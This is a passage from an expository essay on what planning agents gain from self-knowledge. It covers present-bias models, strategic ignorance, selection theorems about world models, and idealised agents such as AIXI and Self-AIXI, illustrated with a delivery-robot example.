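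### What it is worth to know about destruction

The same method applies to knowledge of physical vulnerability. Suppose the robot must choose one route for all its jobs. A shortcut through the loading bay yields a reward of 1 per job. The robot considers it equally likely that the shortcut is perfectly safe or that every trip carries a 5% chance of the robot being destroyed before it receives the reward. A detour is certainly safe and yields 0.9 per job.

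If there is only one job, even a dangerous shortcut is worth 0.95, which is more than 0.9. The robot should take the shortcut whether or not it is dangerous, so the knowledge is worth nothing.

Over 20 jobs, the robot earns 18 by taking the detour and 20 by taking a safe shortcut. On a dangerous shortcut, it earns the reward for the first job with probability 0.95, for the second with 0.95², and so on, for an expected total of about 12.2. If the robot doesn't know whether the shortcut is dangerous, it can expect about 16.1 from it, so it takes the detour and earns 18. If it knows, it takes the shortcut only if it is safe and can expect (20 + 18) / 2 = 19, so the knowledge is now worth 1.

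| Jobs | Shortcut if safe | Shortcut if dangerous | Detour | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.52 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.2 | 18 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 18.9 | 90 | 5 |

The knowledge first becomes useful when the robot plans four jobs. From eight jobs onwards, its value rises by 0.05 with each additional job, because a robot that expects to work for longer has more to lose. A dangerous shortcut never earns more than 19 in total, however many jobs the robot plans. So, at least in this example, the value claim holds for knowledge of a deadly risk, and more strongly for planners with long horizons.

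The motivation claim doesn't follow. Consider a robot that assigns zero probability to its own destruction, perhaps because its world model can't represent it. The robot expects 20 from the shortcut and takes it. An engineer who knows the true odds calculates that it will earn about 16.1 on average, and that an informed robot would earn 19. But the robot calculates V as zero for any horizon, because V depends on the agent's own probabilities and no test result can raise a probability from zero. It therefore loses almost 3 on average through ignorance and has no reason to investigate.

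Even a robot that takes the risk seriously may need to know very little about it. To choose between these routes, it only needs to know that each trip through the loading bay has a 5% chance of ending all further reward. It could store that number alongside the lift waiting times without knowing that the bay floods or that water ruins computers. The physical explanation becomes valuable when the robot meets a danger for which it has no number, such as a burst pipe on the detour. If it knows what water does to it, it can avoid the pipe even though the detour isn't on its list of risky routes. So a long horizon makes the number valuable, but the explanation adds value only when the environment is changing or unfamiliar.

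The robot also can't learn about this risk as it learned about its motor, from one failed trip over the hill, because a failed trip through the loading bay would destroy it. Safe trips teach it little. After ten of them, its probability that the shortcut is dangerous should fall from 50% to about 37%, and if the shortcut is dangerous, the robot has a 40% chance of being destroyed before it completes those ten trips. It would have to get the information from somewhere else, such as the records of other robots.

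### When self-prediction backfires

So far, self-knowledge has done no harm to an agent that chooses well. The results are different for an agent whose preferences change as time passes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied people with a present bias, who give extra weight to whatever happens today. At time t such a person tries to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + β(uₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₂ + … )

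where each u is the pleasure or cost of one period and β is less than 1. With β = ½, everything after today counts for half. A robot whose engineers gave double weight to the current day's deliveries would have the same bias.

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare three planners. One has no bias. The other two have β = ½, but the naive one believes it will be unbiased from tomorrow on, while the sophisticated one knows it will be biased every day.

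In their first example, a cinema shows four films on successive Saturdays, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the planner. The planner has to miss one of them to write a report. The unbiased planner writes the report on the first Saturday and loses 3. The naive planner counts future losses at half their value. On the first Saturday it compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which it counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. It puts the report off again on the second Saturday, because 5 is more than half of 8, and on the third, because 8 is more than half of 13. It therefore has to write the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

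The sophisticated planner reasons backwards. It knows that on the third Saturday it would put the report off until the last one. On the second Saturday, it will therefore choose between losing 5 immediately and losing 13 later, which counts as 6.5, so it will write the report then. Knowing this, it goes to the cinema on the first Saturday and loses 5. Predicting its own behaviour makes its loss 8 smaller than the naive planner's.

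In the second example, the planner has a free ticket for one of the same four films. The unbiased planner waits for the film worth 13. The naive planner also means to wait and skips the first two films, but on the third Saturday it prefers 8 now to half of 13 and uses the ticket. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second it would compare 5 with half of 8 and give in then. It foresees this too, so on the first Saturday it compares 3 with half of 5 and uses its ticket on the worst film.

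| | Unbiased | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the film missed | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Value of the film seen | 13 | 8 | 3 |

The sophisticated planner predicts its behaviour perfectly and does worse because of it. Even by its biased preferences on the first Saturday, it would have been better off naive, since a film worth 8 in two weeks counts as 4, more than the 3 it gets. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the planner knows its later choices will not be the best by its present standards.

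O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the first example is typical. Sophisticated planners always do at least as well as naive ones when the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later, but either can do better when the reward is immediate. Sarver (2024) explains in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* that the difference can be large even if the bias is tiny. Suppose no single cost or reward can exceed some limit X. With immediate costs, a naive planner can lose almost 2X however small its bias is, while a sophisticated planner's loss approaches zero as the bias does. With immediate rewards, the sophisticated planner is the one that can lose almost 2X.

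A more accurate self-model isn't always better than a less accurate one, either. In Sarver's version of the report example, the planner knows it is biased but underestimates by how much. Its true β is 0.5. If it believes its future β will be 0.62, it predicts that it would put the report off on the second Saturday and write it on the third, losing 8. Half of 8 is more than the 3 it loses by writing now, so it writes the report at once and does as well as the unbiased planner. If it believes its β will be 0.63, it expects to write the report next week, but keeps putting it off until it loses 13. With an exactly correct belief it loses 5. Sarver also proves that for any given task, a forecast close enough to the truth leads to the same behaviour as a perfect one, but that any error, however small, causes a very large loss on some task.

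In these results, self-prediction backfires only in an agent that knows its later choices will be biased and can do nothing about it. Agents with consistent preferences, like the ones in Omohundro's argument, have no such bias to foresee. An agent that has the bias can escape the harm if it can bind itself. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that on the first Saturday the sophisticated planner would commit itself to the best film, because half of 13 is more than 3, while the naive planner would see no need to. A robot that can lock its schedule in advance would therefore benefit from foreseeing its bias.

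### Choosing not to know

An agent that can't bind itself may be able to control what it learns instead. Suppose the robot that gives double weight to today's deliveries can deliver 4 more parcels on Tuesday by racing around the campus. Racing wears out its bearings, which will reduce its deliveries later in the month by either 6 or 14 parcels, with equal probability. It could run a self-test on Monday to find out which, without losing any deliveries.

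Without the test, the robot expects on Tuesday that racing would lose it 10 parcels later. At half weight this loss counts as 5, which is more than the 4 extra parcels it would gain, so it drives gently. If the test shows that the loss will be only 6, this counts as 3, and the robot will race, for a net loss of 2 parcels. If the test shows 14, it will drive gently, as it would have done anyway. On Monday, the extra parcels and the wear are both still in the future and count equally. The robot can then see that the test could only change its behavior in a way it doesn't want, so it has a good reason not to run it.

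Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse this kind of choice in general. Their agent has inconsistent preferences over time and can consume something that affects its future welfare to an unknown extent. It can learn the extent without giving anything up, but it cannot commit itself to what it will consume or learn later. They show that the agent may stop learning early, and that every equilibrium with such "strategic ignorance" is strictly better for its successive selves than the one in which it learns everything.

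People do turn down free information about their own future, though not always for such good reasons. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. The paper interprets their ignorance as an excuse to overindulge, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's agent uses ignorance to hold back. In both cases, the agent preferred not to learn more about how its choices would affect it, which counts against any claim that planners will always seek self-knowledge.

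### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers doubt that an agent can predict its own choice while it is still deciding. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the view that nobody can coherently do both at once, and Wolfgang Spohn holds a similar view. One of their arguments is about betting. People often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds they would accept on it. But if someone offers the robot a large enough prize for taking the long route, it can take that route and collect. Its willingness to bet then depends on the size of the prize and how good the route is, so we can't use it to measure how likely the robot thought it was to take that route beforehand. A related argument is that such a probability would be useless, because the robot has to choose by comparing the routes, whichever one it thinks it will take.

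Alan Hájek replies to these and other arguments in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggests many theoretical uses for probabilities about one's own options. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the disputed thesis a little differently, as the claim that a deliberating agent shouldn't take predictions of its choice into account. This version is easier to accept. If the robot sets off on the long route because it usually takes that route and so will probably take it today, it is following habit instead of planning.

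Even if Levi were right, a planner could still make most of the self-predictions it needs. The formula for V includes probabilities for hypotheses and test results but none for the act the agent is now choosing. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated planner predicts only what it will do on later Saturdays, then decides what to do on this one. Similarly, a robot planning on Monday for Thursday can predict its Thursday choices because it isn't yet deliberating about them in the way it will on Thursday.

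The dispute matters more in practice when someone else has predicted the agent's present choice. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes a person would pick if they had no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone else, unknown to the psychologist, has seen which box was filled and offers the person a note meant to identify it. The person is 90% confident that the note is right. If they ignore the note, they can expect a dollar, since whichever box they pick is the one the psychologist filled. If they read it, they will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. On one standard version of decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause, it is rational to refuse the note. But to see this in advance, the person has to treat their own undecided choice as something another person could already know.

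*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers whether outside observers also face limits on what they can predict. It discusses the claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent never chooses at random. The difficulty is easy to see when the agent can read the prediction. If the robot reads on Monday that it will be late on Thursday, it may set off earlier and arrive on time. The forecast would then be wrong about Thursday but still useful, because it led the robot to leave earlier.

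## Theorems about what competent agents must have learned

The selection claim is that training will produce self-knowledge. Calculating the value of self-knowledge can't establish this claim, because an agent may already do well without knowledge that would help it. Selection theorems could support the claim, since they prove what any sufficiently competent agent must have learned. Such theorems exist for knowledge of the environment, and their assumptions determine how far they extend to knowledge of the agent itself.

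*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. The result holds for any architecture and training method, and the other proofs build on it.

### What the agent has to be good at

Richens and colleagues describe an environment by its transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that an agent ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the delivery robot, state s might be standing at the library lift, action a might be pressing the call button, and state s′ might be the lift arriving within a minute. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with limited errors.

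A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence whose subgoals the agent must achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

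Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem is about a bounded agent, which has a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, the bounded agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't require the agent to plan or have consistent preferences.

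The environment must be fairly simple, with a finite number of states, probabilities that never change, and a current state that the agent always sees in full. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, an assumption that matters a great deal for knowledge of destruction.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, an observer might want to know how likely the lift is to come when the robot presses the button.

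1. The observer picks two different actions to serve as signals, such as a beep and a flash.
2. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. Either it beeps and then calls the lift 50 times, with the lift coming at most k times, or it flashes and then calls the lift 50 times, with the lift coming more than k times.
3. The observer notes only whether the robot beeps or flashes.
4. The observer repeats the query with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the robot switches from flashing to beeping.

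The robot can't influence how often the lift comes, so it can only choose the more likely alternative and then keep returning to the lift. Suppose the lift comes 30% of the time. The probability that it comes at most 14 times in 50 is about 0.45, and at most 15 times, about 0.57. A perfect robot therefore flashes when k is 14 and beeps when k is 15. The observer divides 15 by 50 and gets 0.3.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same place. When k is 14, beeping is only about 81% as likely to succeed as flashing, and the robot needs at least 90%. The observer never has to watch it press the button. Its first actions could not be this good for every k unless its policy already contained the information.

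Theorem 1 bounds the error of an estimate P̂ made in this way:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101, because it has one subgoal for the signal and two for each attempt. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
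| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | about 150% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | about 470% |

The bound is pessimistic for common transitions, since the lift example gave an exact answer, but the problem is real for rare ones. An event with a probability below about 1.4% has less than an even chance of happening in 50 attempts, so a perfect robot answers every one of these queries as if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that, for any finite depth, there can be rare transitions that the agent doesn't need to learn. Deeper goals reduce the problem. An event with probability 0.001 begins to affect the robot's answers at 693 attempts, a depth of 1,387.

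### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 2 is about agents whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. For example, if every button on a panel calls the lift with the same probability, any button is a perfect choice, whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy can't narrow down the transition probabilities at all, even if the agent is perfect.

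Together, the theorems support the idea that agents need more knowledge to pursue longer-term goals, but depth is not quite the same as a planning horizon. Eventually reaching the far side of the campus is a single subgoal, so it has depth one however long the journey takes. Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at depth one, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply because the goal isn't about the next step. So neither theorem shows what an agent with one distant goal must have learned.

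Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of Theorem 1, but the extraction still worked. These agents planned with an explicit world model, which the extraction method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model the agent already has, but doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would learn one.

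Even where Theorem 1 applies, it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A robot might choose perfectly between beeping and flashing, yet be unable to look up the lift's reliability when it plans.

### An older theorem with a similar slogan

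In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that controls a system, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Richens and colleagues argue that the proof supports a much weaker claim than the slogan. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as a model.

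However, the regulator could assign the same action to every state. If constant heat kept a room's temperature steadiest, a heater with no thermostat would count as a model of the room. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because an observer can use the recovered probabilities to predict what the environment will do.

### Average performance and hidden facts

A robot that is excellent at 999 goals and hopeless at one doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 1. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average over a specified collection of goals. The agent may also choose randomly between actions, as many trained systems do.

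The proof treats each either-or query as a bet. Let m be the amount by which the better bet's chance of winning exceeds one half, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better bet wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the agent's regret is 0.75w. An agent whose regret on this bet is 0.075 therefore makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. If the two bets are almost equally likely to win, the agent loses very little by choosing the wrong one. So to perform well, an agent only has to be right about questions with fairly clear answers.

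For an agent that can see the whole state, Nayebi bounds the average error in the recovered transition probabilities. But if the robot's world has a million possible transitions and ten of them involve the loading bay, the robot can be completely wrong about those ten and still have a tiny average error.

Nayebi then considers agents that see only part of the state. A test consists of a series of actions and a question about what the agent will observe, such as whether it will see the top of a ramp after driving forward for a minute. The agent bets yes or no. These bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet yes whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeats the choice with different odds.

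The result about memory is the most relevant to self-knowledge. Suppose the robot is at the foot of a ramp and its camera shows the same view as yesterday. Yesterday its wheels were sound and it had an 80% chance of getting up. Today a wheel has slipped three times, and its chance is 20%. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way on both days, and its average regret will be at least 0.375 whichever way it bets. So a robot with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes a day with a worn wheel from a day without one. Nayebi proves this for any two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets.

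In this example, the robot must track its own condition to be competent, but only because the tests include ramps. Nayebi writes that no such theorem can make an agent "distinguish internal states that are never tested by the goals". A robot that only ever works on flat ground can be competent without tracking the state of its wheel.

Nayebi also shows that an agent in changing conditions must keep track of which condition applies whenever a change would reverse a clear bet. He compares the internal variables that do this to emotions and to the bodily states that keep an animal in balance. One of these variables could well track whether the agent's charge is low, but the same proof would apply to a variable that tracks the weather.

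### Goals the agent can't check

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends Theorem 1 but still requires competence at every goal. If the agent can act randomly, its failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise it could answer every query by tossing a coin, which would give it at least half the best possible chance of success and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, because with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error for a transition of probability 0.5 rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

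The extension to partly hidden environments implies that even an agent that sees the same thing in every state must have learned the transition probabilities if it meets the standard. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. To do as well as possible on these queries, it only has to choose the right signal and then, since there is no time limit, move at random until it has made all the attempts. If the goals referred to observations instead, the agent might not need to know the hidden facts.

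This affects what an agent must learn about its own hardware. Suppose the robot's planning software runs on a server in a basement that its camera never sees. A goal that mentions water in the basement could force the robot to learn how often pipes burst there. If its goals mention only what it observes, it may need to learn, at most, how often its observations stop.

### A weak motor or a steep hill

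*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with different memories in each.

They write about environments, but their definition also covers a hidden fact about the robot's own body, such as the unknown strength of the earlier robot's motor. At the junction of its two routes, that robot can expect 9 from the hill if the motor is strong and 3 if it is weak, or 5 from the short route either way. The wrong choice loses at least 2. If every good plan passes through the junction and we ignore discounting, the theorem implies that any robot that falls less than 1 short of the best possible result with each motor must reach the junction with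 memories that depend on its motor. If it falls short by 0.5 with each motor, the two distributions of memories must differ by at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Yamin and colleagues also show when an observer could decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. The memory must contain enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a set of additional goals chosen to test one-step predictions.

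But the robot doesn't have to remember that its motor is weak. A weak motor on an ordinary hill and a strong motor on a steep hill could produce exactly the same transition probabilities, and the same memory would then work for both. The theorem requires the robot to distinguish situations that call for different actions, whether the cause lies in the robot or in the hill.

### Why destruction drops out

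Destruction is an absorbing state, meaning that an agent can't leave it. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out destruction. Cifuentes makes the same assumption, and so does Nayebi for environments that the agent can fully observe.

The proof needs this assumption because the robot must be able to try the same transition 50 times and return after each attempt. It can do this with a lift, but it can't try 50 times to survive a flood if an early attempt destroys the robot. The assumption also rules out permanent wear, such as a battery that loses capacity each month and never recovers, even if the robot keeps working.

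Nayebi doesn't make this assumption for partly hidden environments, and one of the paper's counterexamples includes states that the system never leaves. Yamin and colleagues don't assume it either. They assume instead that every good policy has at least some minimum probability of reaching the place where the environments call for different actions.

An observer could therefore use Nayebi's lotteries to measure what a robot has learned about a deadly risk. Suppose a trip through the loading bay destroys the robot 5% of the time. The observer offers the robot a series of choices, each between a bet that it will still be reporting after the trip and one of 20 lotteries. The lotteries' chances of winning run from 2.5% to 97.5% in equal steps. A robot that chooses perfectly prefers the bet to 19 of the lotteries, so the observer estimates its chance of survival at 19/20, or 95%. If the risk were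 only 0.1%, the robot would prefer the bet to all 20, and the observer would estimate its chance of survival at 100%.

However, a single number for the loading bay would be enough, as in the earlier choice between the shortcut and the detour. In the mathematics, destruction is just a state that produces the same blank observation forever, while the policy keeps choosing actions that no longer have any effect.

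### What the recovered model leaves out

A transition probability describes what happens if the agent takes a certain action, not which action the agent will take. The robot's policy might encode exactly what would happen if the robot went to the dock at five o'clock, but not whether it will go.

| What the robot might know | Do these theorems require it? |
|---|---|
| Its later actions | No, because the model takes each action as given |
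| Its future resources | They require it to learn how charge falls, if charge is part of the state and affects its goals |
| Its failures | They can require it to learn how often its wheels slip, but not how often it plans badly |
| What could destroy it | At most as a probability, and only in the versions without the reachability assumption |

The entry on failures refers to the poor routes that the robot plans in two seconds, which are a weakness of its policy. The campus would have the same transition probabilities for a robot that planned quickly and well, so an observer who recovers them learns nothing about this weakness. The theorems therefore cover only part of behavioural self-prediction, mainly the part that the robot could treat as facts about its surroundings.

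### What a theorem about self-models would need

None of these four papers proves that a competent agent must have a model of itself. Such a proof would have to start with an embedded agent, but all four papers, like the theory of AIXI, assume a dualistic one.

The goals would also have to require the agent to separate facts about itself from facts about its surroundings. One goal could be for the robot with the weak motor to predict whether a different robot will get up the same hill, or whether it will get up the hill itself after engineers replace its motor. The robot could get these predictions right if it attributed its failures to its motor, but not if it attributed them to the hill.

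The tests force an agent to learn about its own destruction only if they also include cases where ignorance leads to mistakes. If the robot only has to bet on whether it will survive one trip with a 5% risk, it can bet on survival every time and have no regret. If it bets on surviving a series of trips, the better bet switches from survival to destruction at 14 trips, when its chance of survival falls below one half. With a risk of 0.1% per trip, the switch comes only at 693 trips. Longer tests can therefore force an agent to take account of smaller dangers, provided the tests include those dangers.

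Such a theorem would still apply only to robots that pass the tests. A robot can't learn about a deadly danger from its own failures, so without another source of information, robots might never pass, even if the theorem is true.

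## Idealised agents that predict their own actions

Selection theorems derive what an agent must know from the fact that it performs well. Researchers can also define an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and work out what it could know about itself. The best-known such agent is **AIXI**, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI has no self-model, but several later versions add one.

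### How AIXI chooses

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward rₜ. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, including ones with random events. It gives each environment ν a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. After each percept, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that percept in that environment.

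For example, a 10-bit program might make a light at the lift equally likely to be red or green, while a 13-bit program makes it always green. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. After three green lights the two have equal weight, and after ten the longer program has 128 times the weight of the shorter one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the general rule for planning up to step m. With AIXI's mixture of environments, it becomes

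aₜ = argmaxₐₜ Σₑₜ maxₐₜ₊₁ Σₑₜ₊₁ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Here ξ is the weighted sum of all the environments' predictions, and the double bar separates the percepts from the actions that ξ takes as given. Each Σ averages over what AIXI might see at one step, and each max picks the best action at that step, given everything seen so far. AIXI therefore plans the best action at every point in every possible future.

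### The anvil problem

The formula AIXI uses to evaluate an action includes a maximisation over actions at every later step, and no event in the environment can remove one. Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that AIXI will therefore at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it cannot conceive that an outside event could change its computations.

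A numerical example with a milder accident illustrates the error. Suppose the delivery robot runs AIXI on an onboard computer and has learned exactly how the campus responds to each of its actions. On Monday, it can drive through a workshop that contains a powerful magnet, for a reward of 1, or around the workshop, for a reward of 0.8. On Tuesday, the best route will be worth 5 and the worst 0. The magnet would corrupt the robot's planner, causing it to pick the worst route on Tuesday.

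AIXI assumes it will take the best route on Tuesday, whatever it does on Monday. It values the workshop at 1 + 5 = 6 and the detour at 0.8 + 5 = 5.8, so it drives through the workshop and earns 1 in total. Its model of the campus is correct, and the best route on Tuesday would have earned 5, but AIXI never considered whether it would be able to choose that route.

Good's theorem on the value of information helps explain why AIXI would be curious about the anvil. The theorem requires that the agent will choose well after seeing the result, and AIXI's formula assumes that it will. AIXI calculates that dropping the anvil might reveal something useful and that it will be undamaged and able to use the result. AIXI can consider environments in which its actions stop having any effect once the anvil falls, but people disagree about whether this could teach it to avoid the anvil.

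### Death as missing probability

AIXI can nevertheless give a probability to its own end. Some of the programs it considers stop producing percepts, and no general method can weed them out, because no program can tell for every other program whether it will halt. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. For history h and action a, it is

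L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

If entering the loading bay leads to a green light with probability 0.7, a red light with probability 0.25 and no other percept, the remaining 0.05 is the probability of death. This interpretation fits AIXI well because its policy is defined only for histories that end with a percept, so AIXI takes no further action if the next percept never comes.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to an absorbing state with zero reward. Such an agent can therefore take account of death without explicitly representing it.

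The implicit zero makes the agent's behaviour depend on how its designers write down the rewards. For example, a robot that knows its environment might expect 20 more jobs with a reward of 0.6 each. Staying alive is then worth 12 and dying is worth 0, so the robot avoids any action that would certainly destroy it. If its engineers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −8 and dying is still worth 0, so the robot looks for a way to destroy itself.

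Multiplying every reward by ten would not have had this effect. Subtracting a constant is usually harmless too, because every plan loses the same amount, but here the subtraction stops when the robot dies. The engineers could prevent the change by adding an explicit death state and subtracting 1 there too, so that dying would be worth −20 over the same period. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if its rewards can't be negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. They tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard that would make an agent destroy itself once it became competent enough, though they accept that such an agent would be a safety risk.

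The robot can identify which actions would destroy it equally well before and after the subtraction, so how hard it tries to preserve itself is a poor measure of whether it can represent its own destruction.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and its own survival is misleading evidence. The earlier robot, for example, was unsure whether its shortcut was safe or carried a 5% risk of destruction per trip. After 50 safe trips, it puts the probability that the shortcut is dangerous at 7%, and after 100 trips at 0.6%. If the shortcut is dangerous, fewer than one robot in a hundred will complete 100 trips, but any that do will be almost certain it is safe.

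Martin and colleagues show that this is a general problem. For any risky environment, AIXI also considers a safe version with the same relative probabilities of percepts but no missing probability. Whenever AIXI survives a risk, the safe version gains weight relative to the true environment. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path approaches zero, and the only evidence that could reverse this is its own death.

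This applies only to actions that AIXI takes. If jumping off a cliff is deadly and staying put is safe, AIXI never jumps, so the risky environment and its twin predict the same percepts, and AIXI can keep believing that a jump would kill it. An agent can therefore keep an accurate belief about a danger it avoids, but it gradually loses that belief if it takes the risk and survives.

So AIXI can represent its own destruction as a number attached to an action, even though it doesn't predict its own behaviour. It has no similar way to represent being altered. The magnet in the workshop doesn't stop the percepts, so no probability is lost, and AIXI still values that route at 6.

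### An agent that learns its own policy

AIXI searches through its possible futures again at every step, wasting much of the work from the previous step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues) defines **Self-AIXI**, which replaces most of the search with a learned forecast of its own behaviour. Practical systems do something similar. For example, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trains a network to predict the good moves its search finds.

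Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a mixture of policies that it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h), summed over the policies π

The weight ω(π | h) is its current degree of belief that it follows policy π. Whenever it acts, it gives more weight to policies that made the action likely. It then chooses

π_S(h) = argmaxₐ Q(h, a)

where Q(h, a) is the reward it expects in total if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Only the present choice gets a max.

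For example, the robot might have to choose between a distant job and a nearby one. The distant job is worth 10 if the robot later behaves cautiously, and 2 if it behaves recklessly and runs its battery flat. The nearby job is worth 7 either way. If the robot gives each kind of behaviour a probability of 50%, the distant job has an expected value of 6, so the robot takes the nearby one. Later it observes itself going to the dock when its charge is low, which it would do 90% of the time under a cautious policy and 30% under a reckless one. It now gives caution a probability of 75%, which raises the expected value of the distant job to 8, so it takes that job. AIXI would have valued the distant job at 10 from the start, because it assumes that it will make the best choice later.

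Self-AIXI at first underestimates how well it will act in future. When the time comes, it picks the action that looks best, and as it records more of these choices, it expects better behaviour from itself and can choose more ambitious actions now. Catt and colleagues prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold.

The first concerns actions that Self-AIXI wouldn't normally take. An important step in the proof shows that an agent is nearly optimal if it can gain very little by improving one choice at a time. Suppose it can gain less than β on average from such an improvement, and each reward counts γ times as much as one received a step earlier. Its total shortfall is then less than

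β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

Here α limits how much larger the shortfall can be after an unusual action than after a normal one. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0, the total shortfall is less than 10β. The proof fails if α reaches about 0.11, because the denominator is then zero. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic cases.

The second condition is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original paper didn't prove this for its proposed mixture. The condition is hard to meet because an agent that reasons about a whole class of policies is often too complex to belong to that class. Self-reference can also make prediction impossible. If a robot looks up a definite prediction of whether it will turn left and then does the opposite,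 the prediction is always wrong.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid this problem with a **reflective oracle**. This imaginary device answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if the program consults the same oracle. The contrary robot could ask whether it is more likely than not to turn left. The oracle would answer yes or no with equal probability, so the robot would turn left exactly half the time and neither answer would be wrong. Wyeth and colleagues use such oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

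Self-AIXI assumes that the agent and its environment are independent, so it learns about its policy only from its actions and about the environment only from its percepts. Suppose a robot's planning software runs on a server in a basement that the robot can't see, and the robot notices that it has been picking poor routes. It can conclude that its policy picks poor routes, but it can't treat the poor routes as evidence that the basement is flooding.

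Self-AIXI can represent the magnet's effect to some extent, because a policy can depend on the whole history. It might consider a policy that chooses well until the robot has visited the workshop and badly afterwards. If Self-AIXI gave this policy enough weight, the robot would take the detour. Self-AIXI would then predict a change in its own behaviour without knowing anything about magnets or circuits.

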